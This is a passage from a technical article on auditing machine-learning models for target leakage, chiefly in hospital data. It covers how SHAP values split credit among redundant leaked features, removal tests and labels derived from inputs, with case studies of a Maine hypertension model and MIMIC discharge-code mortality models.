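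In *AquaSense-ICS*, Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) carried out part of such an audit on the first release of their water-monitoring data. A random forest had sorted the rows into three water-quality classes almost perfectly. Air temperature had the highest mean absolute SHAP value, 36% above that of dissolved solids in the water. Three air measurements and altered copies of them accounted for about 67% of the total. An expert would ask why air measurements should determine water quality. They did so here because the label came from a threshold rule over eight columns, all of which were among the model's inputs.

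Neji and colleagues conclude that explanations can be used to audit a dataset. However, all 28 inputs were either columns in the labeling rule or copies of them, so any ranking would have put a leaked column at the top. Air temperature's prominence was a good reason to suspect a leak, but confirming the leak required knowing the rule.

### Redundant leaks divide the credit

Hospital tables often record one event in several columns, such as a discharge code, a billing category and a transfer. To see what this does to a ranking, give the earlier example *n* identical copies of L, any one of which is as informative as all of them together. A adds 0.10 if it comes before every copy and 0.05 otherwise. It comes before every copy in 1/(*n* + 1) of the orders, so

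A = 0.05 + 0.05/(*n* + 1)

The copies share the rest of the 0.75 equally, so each gets (0.75 − A's share)/*n*. With two copies, A gets 0.05 + 0.05/3 ≈ 0.067 and each copy gets 0.683/2 ≈ 0.34. With ten copies, A gets 0.05 + 0.05/11 ≈ 0.055 and each copy gets 0.695/10 ≈ 0.07.

| Copies of L | SHAP value of each copy | SHAP value of A | Sum over the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.675 |
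| 2 | 0.342 | 0.067 | 0.683 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.695 |
| 14 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.697 |

With ten copies of the leaked feature, no single copy stands out, although together they account for 93% of the difference between the starting risk and the prediction. With 13 copies, each has exactly the same SHAP value as A, the legitimate feature, and with 14, A ranks first.

The remedy is to add up the SHAP values over groups of related features. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) recommends this for data with very many features, such as gene measurements. The auditor should add the signed values for each patient before taking absolute values, because some features in a group can raise a prediction while others lower it.

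In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prefer to treat each group as a single player. The group of L's copies then gets 0.675 however many there are, whereas summing the values of ten separate copies gives 0.695. The two methods agree if the groups are independent and the model adds up their effects. In the example the effects overlap. L alone raises the risk by 0.70 and A alone by 0.10, but together they raise it by only 0.75. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to use the sum, which is not a true Shapley value for the group. For finding leaks, though, the difference is too small to matter, and the sum requires no new calculation.

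SHAP rarely divides credit equally among copies of a feature in real data. In the water data, temperature had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.116, a rescaled copy 0.061 and a noisy copy 0.028. When Neji and colleagues switched from path-dependent to interventional TreeSHAP, the rescaled copy moved from third place to second. When they left out the synthetic rows, it came first. Temperature and its copies together accounted for about half of the total under both versions of TreeSHAP (50.1% and 51.8%). Group rankings are therefore more dependable than column rankings, as long as the auditor knows which columns belong together. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping columns by meaning or by statistical dependence. Grouping by dependence can catch copies whose names look unrelated.

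### Explaining the model or explaining the data

The equal shares in the table assume that knowing one copy of L reveals all the others. This holds for observational SHAP values, because they estimate the unknown features from the known ones. Interventional SHAP values don't account for dependence between features. If the model uses only one of ten copies, and L and A are independent, interventional SHAP gives that copy the full 0.675 and the other nine zero. The leak is then easy to see, but if the modeler deletes that column and retrains, the model can use another copy instead.

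Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while observational SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses. In a test on loan applications, changing the features that interventional SHAP ranked highest reduced the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those that observational SHAP ranked highest. In a test where the aim was to learn which genes drove a simulated drug response, the observational ranking found more of the right genes.

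A leak audit is mainly meant to show what the model uses, so interventional values are the natural first choice. Observational values may help after the modeler has dropped a leaked column. If the dropped column still gets credit, the remaining features carry some of its information. Chen and colleagues suggest this kind of check for sensitive features that a modeler has excluded, though they note that simple correlations can serve the same purpose.

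*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a drawback of each version. Observational values require an additional model of how the features relate to one another, while interventional values require running the model on unrealistic combinations, such as a patient with a brain-death code who went home. Path-dependent TreeSHAP falls between the two because it uses only the relationships the trees have learned. Jullum and colleagues warn that its values can be highly inaccurate when features are dependent.

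A column can have a high SHAP value even if the model could predict just as well without it. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which one feature influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third affects the outcome directly. The first feature adds nothing once the third is known, but it still gets a positive Shapley value because it is informative when it is added before the other two. Similarly, removing one copy of a leak may not reduce the model's accuracy, so a removal test should take out all the copies together.

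### Signs of a leak and their innocent explanations

The most obvious sign of leakage is one feature that gets far more credit than the rest. In the two-feature example, L gets nine times as much credit as A. But some outcomes have a single strong predictor that is legitimate. For instance, the number of earlier admissions may dominate a model of hospital readmission, and it is not a leak if it counts only admissions before the prediction is made.

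If the risk jumps at one value of a feature and is almost flat on either side, the label may have been defined by a threshold on that feature. In the autism-screening data described earlier, a column with the total questionnaire score would produce a jump just above 3. The treatment thresholds described in the previous section can also cause jumps. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that the risk of death among pneumonia patients rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure falls below 80, although blood pressure on arrival is a legitimate input. Decision trees also tend to produce steps of their own, because each split cuts the data at a single value.

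A treatment or administrative field near the top of the SHAP plot is suspicious because staff may have filled it in as a result of the outcome, but it isn't always a leak. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated hospital patients, some with kidney disease, and trained boosted trees on smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. Insulin came first in the SHAP plot, although it had no effect on the kidneys, because diabetes caused both the prescriptions and the kidney disease and the model had no column for diabetes. If the prescription was on record before the prediction, insulin is a useful stand-in for diabetes and not a leak. Similarly, a model in *Explainable AI for Trees* that predicts how long a procedure will take can safely use the operating room number, because the hospital knows the room before surgery.

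### Why weak and rare leaks rank low

Mean absolute SHAP combines how strongly a feature affects patients with how many patients it affects. For a linear model, Chen and colleagues give the interventional SHAP value as β(*x* − μ), where β is the feature's weight and μ its average. If a share *p* of patients have a yes/no code, its value is β(1 − *p*) for those who have it and −β*p* for those who don't. For a positive β, the mean absolute value is therefore

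*p* × β(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) × β*p* = 2β*p*(1 − *p*)

In the previous section's hypothetical example, staff enter a code only after a readmission, and only for 2% of the patients who return. If 8.9% of patients return, *p* is 0.00178. If the code adds 4 to the log-odds, it multiplies the odds by about 55, but its mean absolute SHAP value is only 0.014. A legitimate feature that half the patients have would rank higher with a β of 0.03, which raises the odds by only 3%.

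Beeswarm plots help here because they show individual patients. In the mortality data of *Explainable AI for Trees*, many medical tests had low average importance, but an extreme result greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. Sorting by the largest SHAP value, as in step 3, brings such features to the top. Balancing the data, as Liu and colleagues did, also helps. If patients who returned make up half of the background rows and half of the explained rows, *p* rises to 0.01 and the mean absolute SHAP value rises to 0.079, more than five times as high.

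A weak leak is harder to find because the column reveals only a little about the outcome. It has a small effect on every patient's prediction, so neither its average nor its maximum SHAP value will stand out. A fixed cutoff can miss even a leak that ranks highly. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that another attribution method could rank planted leaks highly even when none passed the detection threshold.

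### SHAP compared with reading a glass-box model

When a risk factor has a reversed sign, as asthma does in the pneumonia data, its graph in a glass-box model shows a score below zero. A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values would not reveal the problem because it doesn't show direction. A beeswarm plot would place the patients with asthma to the left of zero, but the auditor might not look that far down the ranking. Lengerich and colleagues estimate that a history of asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, or 0.22 in log-odds. If, hypothetically, one patient in ten had asthma, the formula above would give a mean absolute value of only 0.04. Asthma would therefore be easier to find by reading all the graphs than by checking the top of a SHAP ranking.

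The two methods can also produce the same curves. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that if a model is a sum of single-feature curves, interventional SHAP recovers those curves, even when the features are correlated. A dependence plot then matches the centered shape function. If the model has interactions, SHAP divides each one equally among the features involved, so patients with the same value of a feature can have different SHAP values, and the dots scatter. A reversed sign that holds only for some patients, such as the young, may be hard to see in that scatter. A GA2M would show it in a separate heat map.

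Neither method explains why a sign is reversed. In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, age raised the risk of kidney disease in the general population but lowered the predicted risk among hospital patients. Old age and kidney disease both led to hospital admission, so a younger patient was more likely to have been admitted because of the disease. The model correctly described the hospital patients, and a glass-box model would have learned the same pattern.

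Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, propose training an additive model on the same data as a check. SHAP explanations for that data are generally trustworthy if the additive model matches the black box's accuracy, but they may hide interactions if it doesn't. Supporters of glass-box models can point out that SHAP therefore works best where it is least necessary, since an auditor who has an equally accurate additive model can read that model directly, without choosing a background or a version of SHAP.

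Such models are often available for clinical tables. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten types of model on data from 442,067 survey respondents, some of whom had had a heart attack. Without two features that reflected an existing heart diagnosis, the EBM had an AUC of 0.843 and the best of the other models had an AUC of 0.844.

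*Explainable AI for Trees* argues for SHAP partly on the basis of accuracy, reporting that boosted trees beat linear models and neural networks on three medical datasets. In a simulation where only age and body mass index affected the outcome, a linear model also gave weight to irrelevant features once the true relationship became nonlinear. This is a good argument against linear models but not against additive models, which can fit curves.

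SHAP is useful for a leakage audit because an auditor usually has to examine the model a hospital plans to use, which may be a black box with thousands of features. SHAP can also divide up a model's error instead of its prediction. Lundberg and his co-authors did this for a model of procedure times with 2,185 features, using three years of later data to simulate deployment. The share of the error attributed to general anesthesia spiked soon after the start, and they traced the spike to a temporary fault in the hospital's record system that nobody had noticed. A leaked feature should cause a similar change in live use, because it reduces the error on past records but stops doing so when its values aren't available at prediction time.

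An auditor can use both SHAP and an EBM to look for leaks, because a leak is in the table and any model trained on that table may use it. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed the two suspect features, all ten models lost almost the same amount of AUC, between 0.049 and 0.051. An auditor who has to approve a set of boosted trees can therefore train an EBM on the same table and read its graphs alongside the SHAP plots. The EBM is less reliable when the leak depends on a combination of three or more columns, because it has no terms for combinations larger than pairs.

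## Deciding whether a suspicious feature is a leak

A SHAP ranking or a shape function shows that a model relies on a feature, but not whether anyone could have known the feature's value at prediction time. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues, whose letter criticized the blood-pressure model described earlier, make the stronger claim that no statistical method can identify leakage. They recommend a conceptual pathway showing how each predictor affects the outcome over time. A feature that turns out to be a consequence of the outcome doesn't belong in the model, however well it predicts.

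### Why a ban on future information is not enough

The "no time machine rule" is harder to apply than it sounds. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when staff collect a blood sample, when the laboratory produces the result, and when a doctor can see it. These times can be hours apart, and only the last one matters for a live model. They also warn against using the final value in a database in place of an earlier one, since staff may have changed it in between. To check a model that runs at 6 a.m., an auditor has to rebuild the record as it looked at that time.

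Even a model that follows the rule exactly can have a problem. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, by Davis, Matheny, Balu and Sendak, recommends that modelers consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions. It describes both appropriate and inappropriate label leakage, and calls for clinical and technical staff to weigh the tradeoffs. This use of "leakage" is looser than the time-based definition, under which every leak is illegitimate.

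To illustrate the three terms in their everyday senses, suppose a hospital wants to predict which COVID-19 patients will go to intensive care, and one column records whether a patient was on a ventilator.

Whether a feature is a leak can depend on the model's cadence, which is how often it makes predictions. If the model runs only once, when the patient arrives, a feature showing that staff connected a ventilator two days later is a leak. A model that runs every hour can use the fact that staff connected a ventilator an hour ago. Its training table needs a row for each hour, containing only what was on record by then. A single "ever ventilated" column copied into all the rows would leak future information into every row from before the patient was ventilated.

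Perspective concerns who will use the prediction. The doctor who put a patient on a ventilator learns nothing from a prediction based on that decision. A manager estimating how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need tonight may not know about the patient, so the ventilator column could be useful in a model built for the manager.

Applicability concerns which patients still need a prediction. Ventilation usually starts only after a patient has reached intensive care, so most ventilated patients no longer need a prediction of whether they will be admitted there. The modeler can exclude patients from the hourly predictions once they reach intensive care, and the ventilation column can then do much less harm.

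### The removal test

In a removal test, the modeler retrains the model without a suspected feature and measures how far its performance falls. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues ran this test on the ventilation feature, using real data on COVID-19 patients. Without the feature, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and precision, the share of flagged patients who went to intensive care, fell from 0.49 to 0.17. This drop in precision means that false alarms rose from about one to about five for every correct alarm.

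These numbers measure how heavily the model depended on ventilation. Ventilation counts as a leak because of the order of events in a hospital, which the researchers knew before they ran the test.

Removing a legitimate feature can cause a larger fall. One of Ben Ammar and Karamti's autism-screening models uses only demographic features and medical and family history. When they removed its two age features, the AUC fell from 0.766 to 0.536, nearly twice the fall for ventilation. Yet age is known before anyone fills in the questionnaire and plays no part in its score. Removing any strong predictor will cause a large fall if nothing else in the table can replace it.

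A small fall in AUC after removing a feature doesn't show that the feature is legitimate either. The invented discharge code from the first section appears for 60% of the patients who died and 1% of those who survived, and gives an AUC of 0.795 by itself. Suppose the data also include a billing item that appears for 54% of the deaths and 1% of the survivors, and only for patients who also have the code. The two columns together still give about 0.795. If the modeler removes the code, the billing item gives ½ + (0.54 − 0.01)/2 = 0.765. The AUC falls by only 0.03, although all of the model's performance above chance comes from leaks.

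The size of the fall also depends on the measure. Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two features from their heart-attack models: an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest CT scan. AUC fell by about 0.05. For the explainable boosting machine, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all alarm thresholds, fell by more than a third, from 0.421 to 0.263. Only 5.7% of the respondents had had a heart attack. When an outcome is this rare, a leak can raise precision much more than AUC, so an auditor should report both measures.

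Bin Tareaf and colleagues sorted their 39 features into tiers of leakage risk before they fitted any model. This is good practice because it stops modelers from deciding what counts as a leak after seeing how much removing it hurts performance. Also removing the feature for an earlier stroke lowered the AUC by about another 0.008. With only the 15 features that people can report without a clinician, the AUC was still about 0.82.

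The falls can't show where in this sequence the leakage ends. Stroke and angina share causes with heart attacks and may well come first, which would make them ordinary risk factors. The outcome is whether a respondent has *ever* had a heart attack, so without dates nobody can tell which came first. Applicability is a better argument for dropping the angina diagnosis, because people with diagnosed heart disease are already known to a doctor and a screening survey is of little use for finding them.

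The removal test is most informative after the auditor has decided on other grounds that a feature is illegitimate, because it then measures how much of the reported performance to disregard.

### Labels computed from the inputs

Ben Ammar and Karamti designed their audit method, CLEAR-RD, for labels computed from the inputs by a fixed rule, *y* = *g*(*X*ᵣ), where *g* is the rule and *X*ᵣ the features it uses. The auditor first identifies *g* and *X*ᵣ, then builds three feature sets to compare models with and without the features in *X*ᵣ. In later stages, the auditor checks whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, compares subgroups, and states what the model may be used for.

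They applied it to a merged table of 1,054 toddlers and 6,075 older children, adolescents and adults. The two groups had answered different ten-item questionnaires.

| Feature set | Inputs | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Questionnaire score, ten answers, background features | 1.000 |
| Without the score | Ten answers, background features | 0.946 |
| Background features only | Age, age group, sex, history of jaundice, family history of autism | 0.766 |

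In the middle row, dropping the score lowers the AUC by only 0.054, to 0.946. An auditor who stopped at this removal test might accept the model as sound, although its inputs still include the answers that make up the score.

Ben Ammar and Karamti exposed the leak more directly by tabulating the label against the score. Among toddlers, the cutoff of 3 described earlier perfectly separated the 728 with the label from the 326 without it. For the older group, they used a cutoff of 6. Nobody below it had the label, but of the 2,880 people at or above it, 1,804 had the label and 1,076 did not. Ben Ammar and Karamti therefore describe the toddler rule as exact and the older group's rule as approximate.

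The older group's label may be less approximate than it looks. If those 1,076 exceptions were unpredictable, no model could have reached an AUC of 1.000 on held-out rows, so the full feature set must determine the label almost completely, perhaps through a higher cutoff or one that varies with age. A table with a row for every possible score could test this, since a table with one cutoff tests only the rule the auditor already has in mind.

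The toddler table is also a partial exception to the claim that no statistical method can identify leakage. A perfect match in 1,054 records is very hard to explain unless somebody derived one column from the other. But the auditor has to think to tabulate the score, and a partial match like the older group's could also come from a good, legitimate predictor.

SHAP played no part in this discovery. Ben Ammar and Karamti ran it only on the background features, as a sanity check after removing the questionnaire. It helped them find a second flaw when the two age features ranked highest, and they realized that age indicates which questionnaire a person had answered. About 69% of the toddlers had the label, compared with 30% of the older group. Toddlers make up 28.8% of the people with the label and 7.1% of those without it, so a column that only separated toddlers from everyone else would have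 an AUC of ½ + (0.288 − 0.071)/2, or about 0.61.

Training separate models for the two groups removes this advantage. The AUC fell from 0.766 for the merged table to 0.615 for toddlers and 0.733 for the older group. This is probably not target leakage, since age rather than the outcome determined which group each person was in. But the merged figure overstates how well background features predict the label within either group.

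Deleting the columns that appear in a labeling rule may not remove the leak if other columns carry the same information. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a review, distinguishes direct leakage, which comes from the measurements that define the disease, from proxy leakage, which comes from features that correlate with those measurements. Proxies alone improved every model it tested and raised the accuracy of one by 5%. But correlation with a diagnostic measurement is not enough to show that a feature is a leak, because a genuine early sign of kidney disease should correlate with it too.

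*Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring Using Thermoelectric Energy Harvesting* describes the same difficulty in industrial equipment. Its fault labels come from rules about temperature, sound and cycling. The researchers removed the fields that directly encoded those rules, but acknowledge that a classifier might reconstruct them from the remaining sensor readings. Their scores therefore measure how well the model agrees with the rules. Showing whether it detects real faults would require independently verified faults. For autism screening, Ben Ammar and Karamti likewise call for validation against clinical diagnoses.

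Measurements that define a disease are sometimes appropriate features. *CardioMeta* (2026), which covers diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease, also reports results with the current diagnostic measurements left in. It treats these results as a measure of how well a model can identify disease that is already documented. As with the kidney models in the first section, the same column can support a claim about classification and invalidate one about prediction. In the autism data, even a claim about classification is of little use, because anyone who has the ten answers can add them up.

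### Test orders and treatments that reflect a doctor's suspicion

A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The order may be on record before the model runs, and it predicts a heart attack even if the result is still unknown, so a model that uses it has learned what the doctor suspects.

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) calls such entries clinician-initiated data, which include prescriptions, referrals and orders for non-routine tests. The result of a test is not clinician-initiated, because it reflects the state of the patient's body. In the paper's example, patients with abnormal white blood cell counts are on average more likely to survive three years than patients with normal counts from tests at unusual hours, because a blood test in the middle of the night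 usually means that a clinician was worried about the patient.

To find out how much this kind of information can predict, they trained neural networks on hospital charges from 42.9 million admissions at 973 hospitals. The charges list what staff did for each patient but don't include test results, vital signs or notes. The models used charges through the end of the first calendar day, plus demographic and admission details. The comparison figures come from published models that used complete health records.

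| Outcome | AUC with first-day charges | AUC with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of about a week or longer | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders". They argue that a model should beat the figures for charges before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients. In their example of how a weaker model could mislead, a doctor orders a test to check for a dangerous condition, the result is normal, and the doctor rules the condition out. The model, which learned from the order, still predicts a high risk. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out why, those orders may raise the predicted risk again.

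The full-record models covered 216,221 patients at two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, whereas the charge models might have only 30 minutes for a patient who arrived late at night. With equal time, the gap might have been smaller. But similar scores don't prove that two models use the same information. A full-record model could get most of its accuracy from vital signs and laboratory results, which overlap with the orders they prompt. The study shows that doctors' actions are enough to predict these outcomes fairly well, but not that the full-record models relied on them.

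A SHAP ranking would not settle whether a suspicious feature is a leak. According to Yang and colleagues, neither feature importance nor a single removal test can establish how much a doctor's judgment contributed. A worried doctor may also have a patient's blood pressure taken more often, so removing the doctor's orders leaves other traces of the same worry in the record.

Researchers disagree about whether to call these features leaks. Yang and colleagues don't, provided the order was visible when the model ran. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, do call this label leakage. They found that a sepsis model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment. Yang and colleagues' narrower usage fits the earlier distinction between leakage and late prediction. Unlike a discharge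 code, a test order will be available for some predictions, and the model may be usable for those.

Lasko and colleagues defend the use of such information. They point out that a radiologist reading a scan also wants to know who ordered it and why, and they see no reason to forbid a model from using the same information. Their argument is convincing for a model that works alongside the radiologist, after the scan is ordered, but less convincing for an early-warning model, which is meant to alert doctors before they suspect anything. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also see good uses for models built on doctors' actions, such as planning staff and beds. They think differences in doctors' habits may also explain why hospitals have to retrain models that worked elsewhere.

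For an early-warning model, Yang and colleagues propose choosing in advance an observable sign that doctors suspect the disease, such as the first relevant note, test order or treatment. The modeler then evaluates only the predictions made before that sign, and repeats the evaluation with other plausible signs. The method is imperfect because doctors may suspect a disease for hours before they write anything down, and some orders are routine screening. The fall in AUC also doesn't measure how much the doctors' judgment contributed, because leaving out later predictions changes which patients remain and how many of them go on to have the outcome.

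Doctors' decisions can also affect the label. If a study dates the onset of an infection by the first antibiotic, its model learns to predict when doctors prescribe. Yang and colleagues accept this as a legitimate target, but they don't treat success at predicting it as evidence that the model detects the infection itself.

### A decision procedure

*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, notes that the more features a model has, the more likely it is to include an illegitimate one and the harder it is to check each of them. The auditor can start with the highest-ranked features and check all columns from the same source together. If one billing field is a leak, the others from that source probably are too.

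1. Write down who will use the prediction, when, and for which patients. Without this, the remaining questions have no definite answer.

2. Find out when the value became visible in the record system. If that was after the prediction time, the feature is a leak. If nobody knows, leave it out until someone who works with the system can say.

3. Find out how the label was made, and tabulate it against the feature value by value. If the feature helped to define the label, it is a leak in a model that claims to predict the outcome. It may stay in one that only claims to classify a patient's current state.

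4. Ask whether the value exists because a doctor already suspected or was treating the condition. If so, and the value was visible in time, keep the feature but evaluate the model on predictions made before the first sign of suspicion. If it performs poorly there, restrict it to patients whom doctors have already begun to investigate.

5. If the feature passes these checks but its effect contradicts medical knowledge, as with asthma, investigate treatment confounding before changing the model.

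6. Remove all the leaks and their likely copies together, retrain, and report the performance before and after. Then rank the features again, because a leak that shared credit with the removed columns may now stand out.

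## Hospital models whose feature rankings showed a leak

The feature ranking exposed the leak in the blood-pressure model mentioned earlier. Outsiders, rather than the model's developers, pointed out that the most important features were drugs for high blood pressure. Ramadan and colleagues already knew that their diagnosis codes were leaks when they ranked them, so their ranking only illustrated the problem.

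### Blood-pressure drugs in a hypertension model

In *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018) built a model to identify people about to develop high blood pressure. Their records came from 35 hospitals, 34 community health centers and more than 400 outpatient practices, and covered almost 95% of Maine's population. They trained the model on 823,627 people, using each person's 2013 records to predict who would first be diagnosed with hypertension in 2014. They then tested it on 680,810 people, using 2014 records and 2015 diagnoses.

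They started with 15,280 features and kept the 798 that had a statistical association with the outcome. The boosted-tree program XGBoost used 169 of these, including 98 prescriptions, 30 diagnoses and only 6 laboratory tests. This kind of filter usually keeps leaked features, because they tend to be strongly associated with the outcome.

The AUC was 0.917 on the training population and 0.870 on the following year's data. Earlier hypertension models had scored between 0.71 and 0.81. Ye and colleagues credited the improvement to predictors those models had ignored, emphasizing type 2 diabetes, lipid disorders, cardiovascular disease, mental illness, use of health care and social conditions. A trade-press article, HealthExec's *Machine learning predicts hypertension onset from EHR data*, repeated much the same list.

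Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues looked at the online appendix, which listed the 80 most important features. Five of the top six were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure. The conditions emphasized in the article were not near the top.

Ye and colleagues excluded everyone with an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, but they don't describe excluding people who were already taking drugs for it. Someone whose hypertension was treated but not coded could therefore enter the study, and would count as a new case if a doctor entered the code the following year. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues suggest that the model may have been identifying these people.

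The 2018 article contains both facts needed to suspect this. Its list of limitations mentions that some patients with hypertension may have had no recorded diagnosis, but only as a reason the study might underestimate how common hypertension is. Ye and colleagues also knew that a prescription can reveal a missing diagnosis, because they used prescriptions for depression, anxiety and schizophrenia as stand-ins for those diagnoses when privacy rules blocked their access to mental health records. Applying the same reasoning to lisinopril would have exposed the problem.

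### A leak that was on record in time

The prescriptions dated from the year before the predicted diagnosis, so a simple check of recording times would not flag them. They would also be available in live use, unlike a code that staff enter after discharge. Ye and colleagues reported that the model was already running in Maine. Its AUC there may well have stayed close to 0.870, because doctors presumably continued to record some patients' diagnoses after treatment had started.

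A patient who takes drugs for hypertension already had it before the prediction time, even if the code has not yet been recorded. The drugs are therefore legitimate inputs for predicting who will receive a hypertension code, but they are leaks in a model meant to predict new hypertension. Ye and colleagues presented their model as predicting new hypertension, since they wanted doctors to use the predictions for prevention, which is too late for a patient already on treatment. As Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues point out, a doctor who sees such a drug on the chart can infer hypertension without a model.

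*Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* (2026) followed 13,519 men for ten years and used the dispensing of blood-pressure drugs to determine who had developed hypertension. This later study therefore defined its outcome by the same kind of event that the Maine model used as an input.

The Australian models' AUC of about 0.77 is a poor estimate of what the Maine model would score without the drugs, because the Australian study covered only men and looked ten years ahead instead of one. The Maine population was also unusually easy to rank, because 59% of the test group were under 35 and few people that young develop hypertension. Among people aged 65 and over, the Maine model's AUC was 0.744, even with the drugs included.

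Deleting the five drug columns would not fully repair the model. People with treated hypertension would still be mislabeled as new cases, and other columns, such as the number of prescriptions or outpatient visits, could help identify them. It would be better to exclude everyone whose earlier records include a blood-pressure drug. This would also remove some people who take the drugs for other reasons, such as heart failure, but the remaining cases would be much more likely to be new.

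Cleaning up the cases could change the medical findings too. Ye and colleagues report that depression doubled the risk of hypertension among people with no other chronic condition, and they discuss several ways depression or its treatment might raise blood pressure. But people treated for depression see doctors, who may notice and record hypertension that began years earlier. Some of the association could come from this late recording, which removing columns from the prediction model would not fix.

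### From the appendix to a published letter

Ye and colleagues compiled the ranking themselves and published it in January 2018. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues had the knowledge to recognize the leak, and they submitted a letter criticizing the article on May 4, 2018, about three months after it came out. The journal did not accept the letter until January 2021 and published it that February, so most readers had no warning for about three years.

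The journal invited the corresponding author of the hypertension article to reply and received no response. The letter included a request for a new AUC with the leak removed. Without one, readers can't tell how much of the model's 0.870 AUC came from the drug features. The letter's own removal test, on ventilation in COVID-19 patients, used different data and a different outcome, so it doesn't show this either.

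The letter's main evidence is a statistical ranking, which fits poorly with its claim that no statistical method can identify leakage. The ranking narrowed 169 features down to a handful worth questioning, but it could not distinguish a leaked feature from a strong legitimate one. Prehypertension, for example, is blood pressure that is raised but still below the level for a diagnosis. It was associated with more than three times the odds of a hypertension diagnosis (an odds ratio above 3), and a doctor would want the model to use such an early sign. Lisinopril and prehypertension both precede the recorded diagnosis, and both would be expected to raise the predicted risk. Only a reader who knows that lisinopril treats hypertension can see that it is the leaked feature.

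The timing of the diagnoses offers some further statistical evidence. In the model's highest-risk group of 41,329 people, 21.3% received a diagnosis within the first three months and 50.9% within the year. If the risk of a diagnosis had been constant throughout the year, the share in the first three months would have been

1 − (1 − 0.509)^(1/4) ≈ 16.3%

An early excess would be expected if many of these people already had hypertension and only needed an appointment at which someone would code it. It could also arise if the group mixed people at very high risk with people at moderate risk, because those at very high risk would tend to be diagnosed first. Comparing people who took the drugs with people who didn't would be a better test, and reading a sample of their charts would be better still. Statistics can therefore help more in locating a leak than the letter suggests, though in this case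 they could not have confirmed it without medical knowledge.

### Predicting death from discharge codes

Ramadan and colleagues started from the documentation of MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital that thousands of studies have used. The documentation of both recent versions, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, warns against using the diagnosis codes from a hospital admission to predict outcomes of that same admission. The codes in MIMIC-III come from discharge records, and trained staff assign those in MIMIC-IV after reading the signed notes. Neither version records when a code was added or changed, so a modeler can't recover the codes that were known on a given day.

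They therefore knew that the codes were leaks before they fitted a model. Their experiment measured how much the codes could raise a model's scores. It covered 422,534 admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death. The AUCs of about 0.97 were higher than those of published models that had used many more kinds of data from the same database.

The rankings show which codes produced these scores. Ramadan and colleagues ranked the codes by odds ratio for logistic regression, Gini importance for the random forest, and gain for XGBoost. Gini importance measures how well the splits on a code separate patients who died from patients who survived, and gain measures how much the splits on a code improve the model's fit. Their software list includes a SHAP package, but none of the rankings uses SHAP values. The table compares the positions of some of the codes in their published top 20 lists.

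| Diagnosis code | Rank by odds ratio | Rank in random forest | Rank in XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Brain death | 3 | Not in top 20 | Not in top 20 |
| Encounter for palliative care | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Intracerebral hemorrhage | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Do-not-resuscitate status | Not in top 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Acute respiratory failure | Not in top 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Septic shock | Not in top 20 | 3 | Not in top 20 |

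Only cardiac arrest, palliative care and intracerebral hemorrhage appear in all three lists. Brain death, the most obvious leak, is missing from two. Even in the logistic regression, its odds ratio is 113, about half that of cardiac arrest. That would raise a risk of 2% to only about 70%, although a patient with brain death is legally dead. The code is probably rare, since the confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 13 to 948. Other codes, such as those for bleeding with deep coma, may carry some of the same information. As explained earlier, a leak can rank low under SHAP if it is rare or if other features carry the same information. The same is true of other measures of importance.

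An auditor could still have found the problem from any of the three lists, because each has at least one obvious leak near the top. One confirmed leak is enough to reject all the codes from that source.

The list of odds ratios also contains some diagnoses that seem to have little to do with dying, such as transient visual loss (96) and acute maxillary sinusitis (37). Ramadan and colleagues describe these as rare diagnoses and symptoms that were more common among the deaths in this dataset. An auditor who judged codes by medical plausibility might accept brain death as a predictor and spend time investigating sinusitis, although both codes fail the test of timing.

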